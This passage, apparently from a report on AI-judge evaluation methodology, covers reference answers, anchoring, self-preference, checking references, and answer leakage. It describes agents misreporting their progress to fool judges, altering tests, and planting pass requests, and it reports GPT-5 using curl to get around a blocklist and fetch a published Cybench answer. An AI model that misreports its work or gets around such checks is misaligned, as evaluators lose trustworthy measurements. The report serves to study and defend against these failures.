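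This warning is less useful for an incomplete proof, because the judge also has to work out how far the attempt has got. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, point out that knowing one way to solve a problem is not enough to give fair partial credit for an attempt at another. They therefore collected many solutions to each problem from an online mathematics forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade in five steps:

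1. Group the reference solutions by approach.
2. Find the group closest to the submission.
3. Break that approach into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Write a rubric that divides seven marks among them.
5. Check the submission for errors and mark it against the rubric.

The researchers tested this on AI-written olympiad solutions that people had already marked. One set came from MathArena, a site that tests models on competition problems, and the other used problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average difference from the human mark, in points out of seven.

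| Grading method | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini without a reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| With the closest reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| With the closest reference and a rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| With a rubric that gives more marks for harder ideas | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| With a rubric based on intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Without a reference, Gemini could distinguish complete proofs from incomplete ones but gave weak attempts too many marks. Giving every proof the average mark would have done better, with an average error of 1.87 on MathArena and 1.68 on the shortlist. The reference alone helped only a little. Most of the improvement came with the rubric, which specified how much each part of the proof was worth.

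The rubric based on intermediate results awards marks for proving the same statement or an equivalent one, even if the wording and details of the argument differ. Averaging several runs of the simple grader did not consistently reduce its errors, which suggests that the five-step method was not better because of its extra computing. The method can reuse the groups, analyses and rubrics for every submission to the same problem, and repeats only the matching and marking.

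RefGrader still depends on a reference whose approach is close to the submission's. It also treats a contradiction with the reference as an error in the submission, which is safe only if the reference is correct and the judge has interpreted both arguments correctly.

### When the judge writes the reference

An evaluator without reference answers can ask the judge to solve the task first and then compare the submission with its own solution. This makes the judge's reasoning easier to inspect, but it adds no independent information. If the judge calculates 17% of 240 as 42.8, it will reject the correct answer of 40.8, and may do so more confidently because it has its own solution as a reference.

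Lin and colleagues found that this approach helped only judges that were good enough at the task. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it beat ordinary step-by-step judging once the judge could correctly answer more than about half the questions. They expect the threshold to differ between datasets. The approach also made judging ability correlate much more closely with answering ability, so an evaluator could choose a judge by testing it on some questions with known answers.

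An average improvement can hide errors on the questions the judge itself answers incorrectly. In Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise tests, all five judges agreed less with the analysts on those questions when they used their own answers as references than when they had no reference. Each drop could have been due to chance, and in single grading four of the five judges improved slightly. No judge did nearly as well with its own answers as with human-written references.

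In Shi and colleagues' tests on open-ended tasks, judges were 73.3% accurate when they wrote their own references and 73.7% accurate with the researchers' own prompt and no reference. Replacing the judges' references with GPT-4o's in the same prompt raised accuracy only to 74.0%, so better references made little difference until the judges also had clear instructions for using them.

The risk is greatest when one model solves the problem, writes the reference and judges the answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and that the gap was especially large when they used their own references or no reference. For example, a solver that answers 42.8 and repeats the mistake in its reference will mark its wrong answer correct.

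## What should be hidden from the scorer?

True information can bias a verdict. In a course described in *Explain Your Code* (2026), students submit a program and then take an oral exam on it. One AI grader marks the code without seeing the exam transcript, and another marks the exam without direct access to the code. If one grader saw both, clean code would raise the mark for the oral answers, even though that mark should measure whether the student can explain the code. The separation is incomplete, because the exam grader still sees an assessment of the code's style and the lines of code that the examiner quoted.

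Showing a second judge the first judge's verdicts can also make the second opinion worthless. Suppose each judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 4% of items. If the second judge copies the first, both will be wrong on 20%, and the evaluator will see perfect agreement.

### Earlier scores

When a model revises its work until a judge accepts it, the judge's prompt may include the previous draft's score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this affects the next score. Anchoring occurs when an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand.

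The researchers used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric;
- the prompt added that the text was a revision;
- the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score.

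The earlier scores were random numbers below 4, unrelated to the quality of the text. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four randomness settings, and 185,271 of the 192,000 attempts produced valid judgments. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of passes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
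| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although the drop was tiny for two of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the change could be due to chance. Scores for code review fell least, by an average of 0.05, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of task.

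The judges were not told that the earlier scores were random. A judge could reasonably use a real earlier score as evidence, but an evaluator who wanted an independent verdict would then get a mixture of the new verdict and the old one.

Whether the scorer sees a low earlier score may matter more than how low that score is. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero. This probability was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The pattern was weaker or absent in the three Llama models tested the same way. The third condition also added the attempt number, so the earlier score may not explain the whole effect.

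Kapetanovic and colleagues then used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each item, and an older classifier had got about half of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's errors when it judged them afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label and the other added information. The researchers therefore say that the information blocked 48% of error corrections. For items that the classifier had labelled correctly, they showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. It switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 items it had judged correctly without the label.

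Two remedies failed on the one summarisation text used to test them. GPT-4.1's score normally dropped by 0.43 when it was given the added information. Asking it to reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63, and warning it to disregard earlier scores left the drop at 0.46. The warning worked on the messaging data, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. An evaluator would therefore have to test a warning on each judge and task, but leaving out the earlier score avoids the problem.

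The thousands of repeated judgments measure the effect precisely for these 20 texts, but they are weak evidence about other texts. The study also didn't test high earlier scores, so it doesn't show whether they would inflate a verdict.

### Other judges' verdicts

The wrong labels in the first messaging test came from another classifier, so the test also shows that another judge's verdict can interfere with a correction. The physics benchmark *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) guards against this by hiding previous assessments and other submissions from the first grader. A later reviewer may see the first assessment, and an adjudicator receives both assessments if a dispute remains. These later graders need the earlier verdicts because their job is to examine the disagreement.

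*ProofPaths* (2026), a system for assessing students' reasoning, has three AI graders mark the work separately, read each other's reviews and then revise their marks. It uses the median of the revised marks, which limits the effect of one extreme mark. But if marks of 5, 5 and 9 became 7, 7 and 9 after the graders read the reviews, the median would rise from 5 to 7. The first two graders may have corrected an oversight or merely deferred to the third. Keeping the original marks would at least let an evaluator see that the marks had changed.

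A milder option is to withhold information only until the judge has made an initial assessment. In a grading method called VADE, for example, the judge reads the answer before seeing the rubric.

### The identity of the solver

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own work. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The main measure is:

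self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, that model's self-preference is 2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A simple count of wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and it placed its own answer 0.97 places higher than they did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer higher in only 30.2% of comparisons, yet placed it 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

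Even in a panel of eight, one biased vote can change the order. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 4.39. Without each model's ranking of itself, their averages would be about 4.7 and 4.5, which puts Sonnet ahead.

On 200 of the questions, hiding the names made little difference to self-preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric didn't reduce it either. The judges may have been responding to style, or judging answers by the same standards they followed when writing their own. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments, so the study doesn't establish which judges were right about an answer.

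In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Seven models gave their own sets higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

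The researchers then took pairs of sets that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each set either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges scored sets higher with the first label. In a similar test on research proposals, the equivalent label raised overall scores by 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

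The judges in Ansari and colleagues' study saw product names, which they may not have connected with themselves, while Chae and colleagues told each judge which work was its own. Neither study tested this explanation. Evaluators should remove both kinds of label, since doing so takes little effort, but a judge may still favour its own work because of how it is written.

### Judges related to the solver

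Using a different model from the same developer as the scorer may not prevent self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favor other models in their family.

Models can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that, in most of the pairs it tested, the judge favoured models trained on data that the judge had generated. An evaluator may not know about such a link, because developers don't always disclose where their training data came from.

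A judge related to the solver may also share its mistakes, so *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns against treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

A detailed rubric with an official answer may reduce the problem. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no evidence of same-family preference when six model configurations from two families graded exam answers this way. Ansari and colleagues used a much looser rubric, with broad criteria such as accuracy and usefulness, and no official answer. But they also cite work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with yes-or-no criteria, so an evaluator should not assume that a rubric removes it. Where possible, the judge should come from a different family than the model it grades, and a panel should leave out each model's verdict on its own work.

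### The solver's claims and reasoning

A solver can influence a judge by describing its work favourably. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to book a hotel from 30 March but selected 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly failed it. The researchers then rewrote the agent's reasoning to say it had selected 30 March and the system had confirmed the date. They left its actions and the screenshots unchanged, and the judge passed it.

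The study repeated this kind of test with nine judges and 800 records of web tasks. Inventing progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed. Making the reasoning sound more confident, without adding false claims, typically added 5 to 10 points.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning only partly helped. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false passes by 27 points without the warning and 18 points with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increase fell from 7.5 points to 3. A rubric also helped some judges, though less consistently. When a judge became harder to manipulate, it often recognised fewer successful runs.

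The researchers wrote the misleading reasoning themselves, so these figures measure how easily the judges could be misled, not how often agents try to mislead them. The judges are also older models. In a smaller test, however, an agent instructed to sound confident succeeded about as often as one instructed to report problems faithfully, and two judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

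A submission can also contain text aimed at the judge, such as a request for a pass or a claim that someone has already approved the work. The judge has to see the submission, but the evaluator can remove notes that the task didn't ask for, mark the rest clearly as material to be graded, and check factual claims against the files or test results.

### Should the scorer read the transcript?

The transcript contains both the agent's actions and its own account of them. *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations, gives its judge the task, the finished file and relevant reference material, but does not list the transcript among the inputs. A criterion earns no marks if the file lacks the evidence needed to assess it. An agent therefore can't make up for a missing calculation by describing it convincingly in the transcript, but the judge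 also can't tell whether the agent copied a correct figure from somewhere it shouldn't have looked.

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) bases half of the score on the transcript. In this benchmark, agents investigate natural disasters using reports, weather records and satellite data. In one task, the agent has to calculate heat and humidity statistics for the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. The arithmetic is simple, but the agent must choose records that cover the same hours. The judge can check this choice in the transcript, and any sound method can earn full marks.

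EarthVerse's judge receives the task, the stored answer, the agent's answer, a reference method, a rubric and the transcript. For each task, the score is:

task score = ½ × (answer score + process score)

Across the 25 systems tested, the two scores never differed by more than about five points. Ranking the systems by answers alone would give the same order as the combined score, except that two systems near the bottom would swap places. The scores may be close because good methods lead to good answers. But the judge also has information on whether the answer is right when it marks the method, which could influence the process score. Cui and colleagues score the two parts separately to limit this influence, and acknowledge that judge error remains. They have not yet measured the judge's agreement with experts.

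*AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, avoids this influence by hiding the answer key from the judge that marks the transcript. Runs that ended in a correct answer still scored higher. But such a judge can't reliably recognise a transcript written by someone who already knew the answer and included all the required evidence.

The best reason to show the scorer the transcript is that some faults don't show in the result. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent might issue the correct refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The customer receives the same reply either way. Mohammadi took correct runs and added one fault to each, including 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type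 of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 correct runs.

However, reading the steps did not make the judge check the reply. Some runs ended with one of four invented promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. The judge caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. It also did worse in a small test with a real agent, flagging 6 of 13 faulty runs. Mohammadi's main test covers one simple environment with artificial faults, so its perfect result is unlikely to carry over to longer tasks.

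The result also depends on which question the judge answers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) measured how much evaluators' scores changed when researchers withdrew data from scientific tasks. A judge that saw the transcript changed its overall score by 0.25, barely more than the 0.22 change in the ordinary benchmark score. Its answer to a narrower question, whether the analysis supported the conclusion, changed by 0.49.

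A record of a coding agent's changes can expose shortcuts. The grader in *sudo L7* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, sees the agent's changes alongside the test output, so it can notice if the agent altered the tests. *WeaveBench* (2026), which tests agents that use computers, gives its judge a list of cheating patterns, as well as tools to inspect the files and the transcript.

An evaluator can get much of this benefit without showing the judge the agent's reasoning. *GroundEval* (2026) scores observable actions and ignores private reasoning, partly because a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. In the hotel booking example, the judge would see the click on 31 March but not the claim that the date was correct. The evaluator would still have to watch for claims in places the agent controls, such as code comments or messages its programs print.

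One scorer can also grade the result without seeing the transcript, while another checks the transcript for shortcuts without changing the quality mark. A persuasive account in the transcript then can't raise that mark, and if the agent copied the answer, the evaluator can still exclude the run or give it a zero.

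## What if the reference is wrong, or the judge thinks it is?

Suppose the reference answer to "What is 17% of 240?" is mistakenly recorded as 42.8 instead of 40.8. A judge that always follows the reference will fail every solver that answers correctly. A judge that uses its own calculation instead will pass them if it calculates correctly, but it will also overrule a correct reference whenever it miscalculates. The benchmark would then measure agreement with the judge's own answers, and switching to another judge would change the standard.

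Faulty items can be common even in benchmarks that experts wrote. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter theory problems. The reviewers found a fault in the question or the reference for 30 of them. In another benchmark, solvers had to find the ratio of 1 − cos θ₁₄ to 1 − cos θ₃₄, and the reference was −√2. The ratio can't be negative, because neither quantity can be. The correct answer is 2 − √2, and the reference's author made a mistake in the final step of the arithmetic.

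### Judges with a false reference

In January 2026, *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges by deliberately replacing correct references with wrong ones. The questions came from four datasets: SciQ, which covers science, and NQ-Open, PopQA and FreshQA, which cover general knowledge. Each question had an original reference, a swapped reference and a one-sentence submission to match each, which makes four combinations. One item was the unfinished sentence "Iceland is made up of a series of":

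| Reference | Submission | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| volcanoes (original) | volcanoes | Correct |
| volcanoes (original) | glaciers | Incorrect |
| glaciers (swapped) | volcanoes | Incorrect |
| glaciers (swapped) | glaciers | Correct |

The researchers count these verdicts as right even when the reference is false, and measure how much a false reference disrupts a judge with the reference-polarity accuracy gap:

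gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Each accuracy is the share of correct verdicts across both submissions to every question. A judge that follows any reference equally well has a gap of zero.

Some swaps were random, such as the name of a person from an unrelated question. With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The detailed results show that judges failed in different ways:

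| Judge, with swapped references on SciQ | Passed the false answer that matched the reference | Passed the true answer that contradicted it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o rejected most submissions of both kinds, so it did not simply replace the reference with its own answer. It seems to have passed a submission only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. The small Qwen model usually passed a submission if either one supported it.

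In a real benchmark, a judge like GPT-4o would make a question with a wrong reference almost impossible to pass. The Qwen model would accept most of the correct answers, though the study counts these decisions as errors because they depart from the reference. But it would also accept wrong answers that repeated the reference's mistake.

Random swaps are an extreme test, because few people writing reference answers would give the name of an unrelated person. The researchers also had GPT-5 write plausible wrong answers, which are probably closer to real mistakes. With these answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

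The judge's confidence seems to matter. Gaps were larger when the false reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly. In another test, the researchers chose questions the judge had got wrong and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open almost disappeared, meaning the judge graded about as well with the original reference, which contradicted its answer, as with the answer itself. Judges may therefore be less likely to overrule a correct reference than an absurd one.

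Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. With random swaps on SciQ, telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its gap from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 66.2. In one case, the swapped reference gave the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge identified Shere Khan as the real answer and failed a submission that matched the reference.

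### Does a more capable judge help?

The researchers conclude that the problem persists as judges become more capable, but their evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes. On SciQ, for example, the gap was 42.3 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 49.3 for Qwen2.5 32B.

Their other results don't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points across the eight combinations of dataset and swap type. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, which work through a problem before answering, had gaps of 40.0 points at the 4B size and 13.8 at 30B, while the ordinary versions had gaps of 44.3 and 49.3 at those sizes. Size alone did not help, but some more capable judges did much better. The study can't show which part of their training made the difference. GPT-4o's results suggest that prompting a judge to reason does not have the same effect as that training.

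An evaluator can test whether a current judge follows the reference by swapping the references on a few dozen items. However, a judge that passes will also reproduce any mistakes in the real references. The evaluator can reduce this risk by checking the references before scoring, and by letting the judge report a suspected error but not change the score.

### Checking a reference without seeing it

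Someone who works out the answer independently may catch an error that an expert reading the reference might miss, because a well-written argument can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *VADE*, used this second kind of check to build open-ended tasks from company filings, court records and other public documents. Their system, published in November, produced 1,000 finance tasks and 372 law tasks, as well as smaller sets in energy and medicine. AI agents do the work in several stages:

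1. One agent builds the reference from exact quotations and written-out calculations. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in its source and recalculates each result.
2. A second agent, the reproducer, receives the aim of the analysis, the quotations and a neutral description of each required output. It works out every output without seeing the reference or how the first agent derived it.
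3. A third agent compares the two sets of outputs, reopens the evidence and finds the cause of each difference. A fault in the reference goes back for repair, and a mistake by the reproducer leads to a fresh reproduction.
4. Once the two analyses match, another agent writes the question and the rubric.
5. One reviewer, with only the information a solver would have, checks that the question has a single answer. Another checks that the question, reference, rubric and sources agree.

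One example compared changes in the profit margin of the storage company Public Storage. In the reference answer, the margin fell by 1.2 percentage points in the second quarter and 0.5 over the half-year, a difference of 0.7 points. The first reproduction left out one of the reference's nine required outputs, the split of this difference between direct and indirect costs, but a fresh reproduction matched all nine.

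Writing the question last keeps it within what the evidence can support. In 20 trials where an agent wrote the question first, five questions later needed corrections to details such as a threshold or the basis of a comparison. When the question came last, only one of the same 20 needed such corrections.

### What the checks found

Independent reproduction exposed faults in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates. To see whether an ordinary inspection would have found them, Chen and colleagues gave 133 of the faulty references, each with its evidence, to two AI inspectors in turn and asked them to look for errors.

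The inspectors correctly identified 76 of the faults (57%), partly identified 15 and missed 42. Many of the missed faults were in references that were internally consistent, but the same evidence also supported another reasonable answer. The test covered only faults that reproduction had already caught, so it can't show whether inspectors would find others that reproduction misses.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol write 50 tasks directly from the same sources in a single session. Of these, 16 had faulty references, compared with 4 of 50 VADE tasks. The checks used to find these faults were similar to those VADE uses during production, so they may have missed the same kinds of fault in the VADE tasks that the production checks missed.

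Many of the problems came from the rubric rather than the reference. At least 76.7% of the delivered tasks had needed repairs, most often because the rubric didn't match the question, for example by requiring an item the question didn't ask for.

Two people with finance backgrounds then reviewed 186 finished tasks. Between them they flagged 15. One of them re-examined those and confirmed substantive faults in 12, leaving 174 (93.5%) without one. In nine of the 12, the rubric required more than the question did. Two had an information cutoff date that excluded necessary evidence, and one had an error or omission in the reference.

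The 93.5% may be too high. The reviewers checked each reference by reading it instead of deriving the answer independently, and checking that way left many faults undetected in the inspector test. One reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other 5, with 4 in common, so a third might well have found more.

The median task used 24.4 million tokens, and the agent that coordinated the others accounted for 88% of total token use. The system delivered about one finance task for every 2.9 candidates. An evaluator who already has questions and reference answers could use a much simpler version, in which a second expert answers each question before seeing the reference.

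On finance tasks, VADE's judge also checks the solver's search record and notes any problems before it sees the reference or the rubric. It then rules on each item and resolves its earlier notes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade every answer separately, and a third judge settles disagreements. If a judge finds a fault in the reference or the rubric, the task goes back for repair.

On 60 finance and law answers, the final rulings matched human graders' rulings on 96.7% of rubric items and 81.7% of whole answers. The law judges skip the first pass, which is done without the rubric, and the researchers didn't test what that pass adds.

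### When both checkers make the same mistake

Reproducing an answer won't reveal an error that both agents make. If the reference's author and the reproducer both read a column of thousands as millions, their answers will match. VADE's comparison agent therefore also checks the assumptions the two analyses share, such as the time period and the version of the source.

The evidence can also be incomplete. In one of the trials where the question came first, a banking task passed independent reproduction because both analyses used the same selected documents. The question allowed solvers to use other sources, and one of these supported a different answer, based on an amount for California. The rubric would have rejected that answer. A reproducer that had to find its own evidence might have discovered the problem, but this would have taken more work.

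Most of VADE's stages ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Agreement would be more convincing if the reproducer came from another developer or used a different method. To find 17% of 240, for instance, one checker could multiply 240 by 0.17 while another added 10%, 5% and 2% of 240.

Human checkers' judgments may not be independent either. For four of the benchmarks in their audit, Ansari, Sun and colleagues gave reviewers the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and classified 71% of them the same way. Both had seen the same preliminary review, which may explain some of their agreement.

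### When the solver corrects the experts

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Most of the problems require a numerical answer, so that the scorer doesn't have to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

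The researchers had at first marked Astra wrong on several other problems. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was correct each time. If they had treated the references as final, they would have recorded the experts' mistakes as Astra's.

Disputed items need more attention as solvers improve. Suppose a solver gets 2% of questions wrong, 4% of the references are wrong, and the errors are independent. When only one of the two is wrong, it will be the reference about two thirds of the time. The evaluator still has to check each dispute, because the solver will be wrong in the other third.

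Some disputes arise because the question is unclear. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. They changed the scoring to accept the conventions the solvers had used. This was fair to the solvers they had tested, but a later solver could use another valid convention and be marked wrong.

### Correcting a reference fairly

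Reviewing only the items that one solver failed can give that solver an unfair advantage, even if every correction is right. Suppose ten references are wrong. On five of these questions, solver A is right and solver B repeats the reference's mistake. On the other five, B is right and A repeats the mistake. Each solver originally scores 5 out of 10, which is the correct score for both. If the evaluator reviews only A's failures and corrects those five references, A's score rises to 10 and B's falls to 0.

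The physics audit has a form of this problem. On four of its six benchmarks, reviewers saw only questions where the original grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in a preliminary run. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, Sol failed 98 of the 202 questions this way. Reviewers judged 86 of those 98 faulty and removed them. Sol had already passed 104 of the 116 questions that remained.

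Sol's score then rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions it had failed would have raised its score even if they had been sound. Claude Fable 5's score also rose, from 47.0% to 75.7%, as one would expect if many of the questions were faulty for every solver.

On the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the choice of questions did not depend on which ones Sol had failed. Sol scored 87.2% and 87.5% after the corrections, ahead of the other models tested. So the audit's finding that the original scores were too low doesn't rest only on the biased selection.

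An evaluator should ideally review every item. If that is too expensive, they could review every item where at least one solver's answer disagrees with the reference, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because there is no disagreement to flag a wrong reference when every solver gives the same wrong answer.

Reviewers should work out the answer before they see the reference or any submission, and should not know which solver raised the dispute. Ansari, Sun and colleagues came close to this on CMT-Benchmark by asking reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference. On CritPt, the official references were unavailable, so reviewers solved the problems themselves and then compared the models' answers with their own.

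The reviewer also has to decide whether the fault lies in the reference or the question. One CritPt question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common conventions to use, which give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer added the missing convention to the question, because changing the reference would only have favoured solvers who used the other convention. After a change like this, every solver has to attempt the new version.

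If only the reference changes, the evaluator can rescore the existing submissions, as long as it does so for every solver and not just the one whose score was disputed. The old references and scores should stay on record. *PHYRD* (2026), a theoretical physics benchmark that adds new problems over time, keeps version records so that its results remain traceable.

### Questions with no trusted reference

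For some questions, nobody can produce a reference that others can reliably check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting an answer unless someone can demonstrate a specific fault in it. If a solver claims that 17% of 240 is 42.8, a critic can point out that 42.8 is about 17.8% of 240. In a long proof, the critic might give a counterexample to one step, which a person could check without understanding the whole proof.

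In this method, one model writes a question and answers it. All the other models then look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault eliminates the question.

In the second stage, another model acts as the solver. The model that wrote the question must either accept the solver's answer or submit a critique with evidence. It can claim that the answer is incorrect, that the answer is too incomplete to check, or that the question is defective. A panel of judges that excludes both models votes on the claim. If the panel isn't unanimous, people decide. A confirmed fault in the answer counts against the solver, and a question with a confirmed fault is removed from the results.

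The method also has to allow for some questions being harder than others, so it estimates difficulty from the results:

P(solver's answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the solver's strength, α is the question writer's ability to set hard questions and find faults in the answers, and δ is how much harder this question is than the writer's average question. If β is one unit greater than α + δ, the answer has a 73% chance of surviving.

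Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight models. The scores were stable when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated with results from conventional benchmarks. The rankings also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people who settled disputes.

A confirmed counterexample proves that an answer is wrong, but a wrong answer can survive criticism if the critics all miss the same error, just as VADE's reproducer can repeat a mistake in the reference. The question writer's own answer can also be wrong and still pass the first stage.

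The method works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a critic can usually point to a specific error that someone else can check. It is less suitable for judging the quality of an essay. It also penalises a correct answer that is too poorly explained to verify, so the score partly measures clarity. The result also depends on who looked for faults, so a stronger critic could later overturn an answer that every earlier critic had accepted.

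## How can answers leak before or after a run?

Isolating a run stops the solver from reading the stored reference answer, but the solver may have learned the answer in training or be able to find it online. The attacker in the SplitBench tests passed twelve tasks this way. Answers can also leak after a submission, because every score the solver gets back contains some information about the reference.

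### Answers learned in training

Language models train on large amounts of public text and code, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks come from public software projects, which also published the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of how much models had memorized. GPT-5 received each task with its reference fix and had 15 turns to elicit memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For the strongest cases, a judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash supplied one task's corrected username rule and its line numbers when given only the task's identifier.

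In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model without that knowledge could write a reasonable fix and still fail. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but its test does not show how much this raised their scores.

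OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken for reasons other than leaks.

An answer can also be well known even if the benchmark never leaked. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any input in order. The best design, with 60 comparisons, was already public. The agent submitted it, showed no sign of searching for a design itself, and received full marks.

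### Answers found on the web

Some benchmarks can't cut off the internet because they test web research, such as BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved detection system had flagged 11 unintended solutions in a multi-agent run of BrowseComp. Anthropic blocked the sites with the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

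Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points instead of 0.24. In the best single-agent run, Anthropic did mark three newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The corrected score may be slightly too low, since the agent might have solved some of the three without the leak. It could also be too high, because the original detection system missed all three and the improved one may have missed others.

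A blocklist on the search tool doesn't stop an agent that can download pages another way. The US standards agency NIST recorded GPT-5 using `curl`, a command-line download program, to get a flag from a published solution to a Cybench challenge.

### What each protection prevents

| Protection | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
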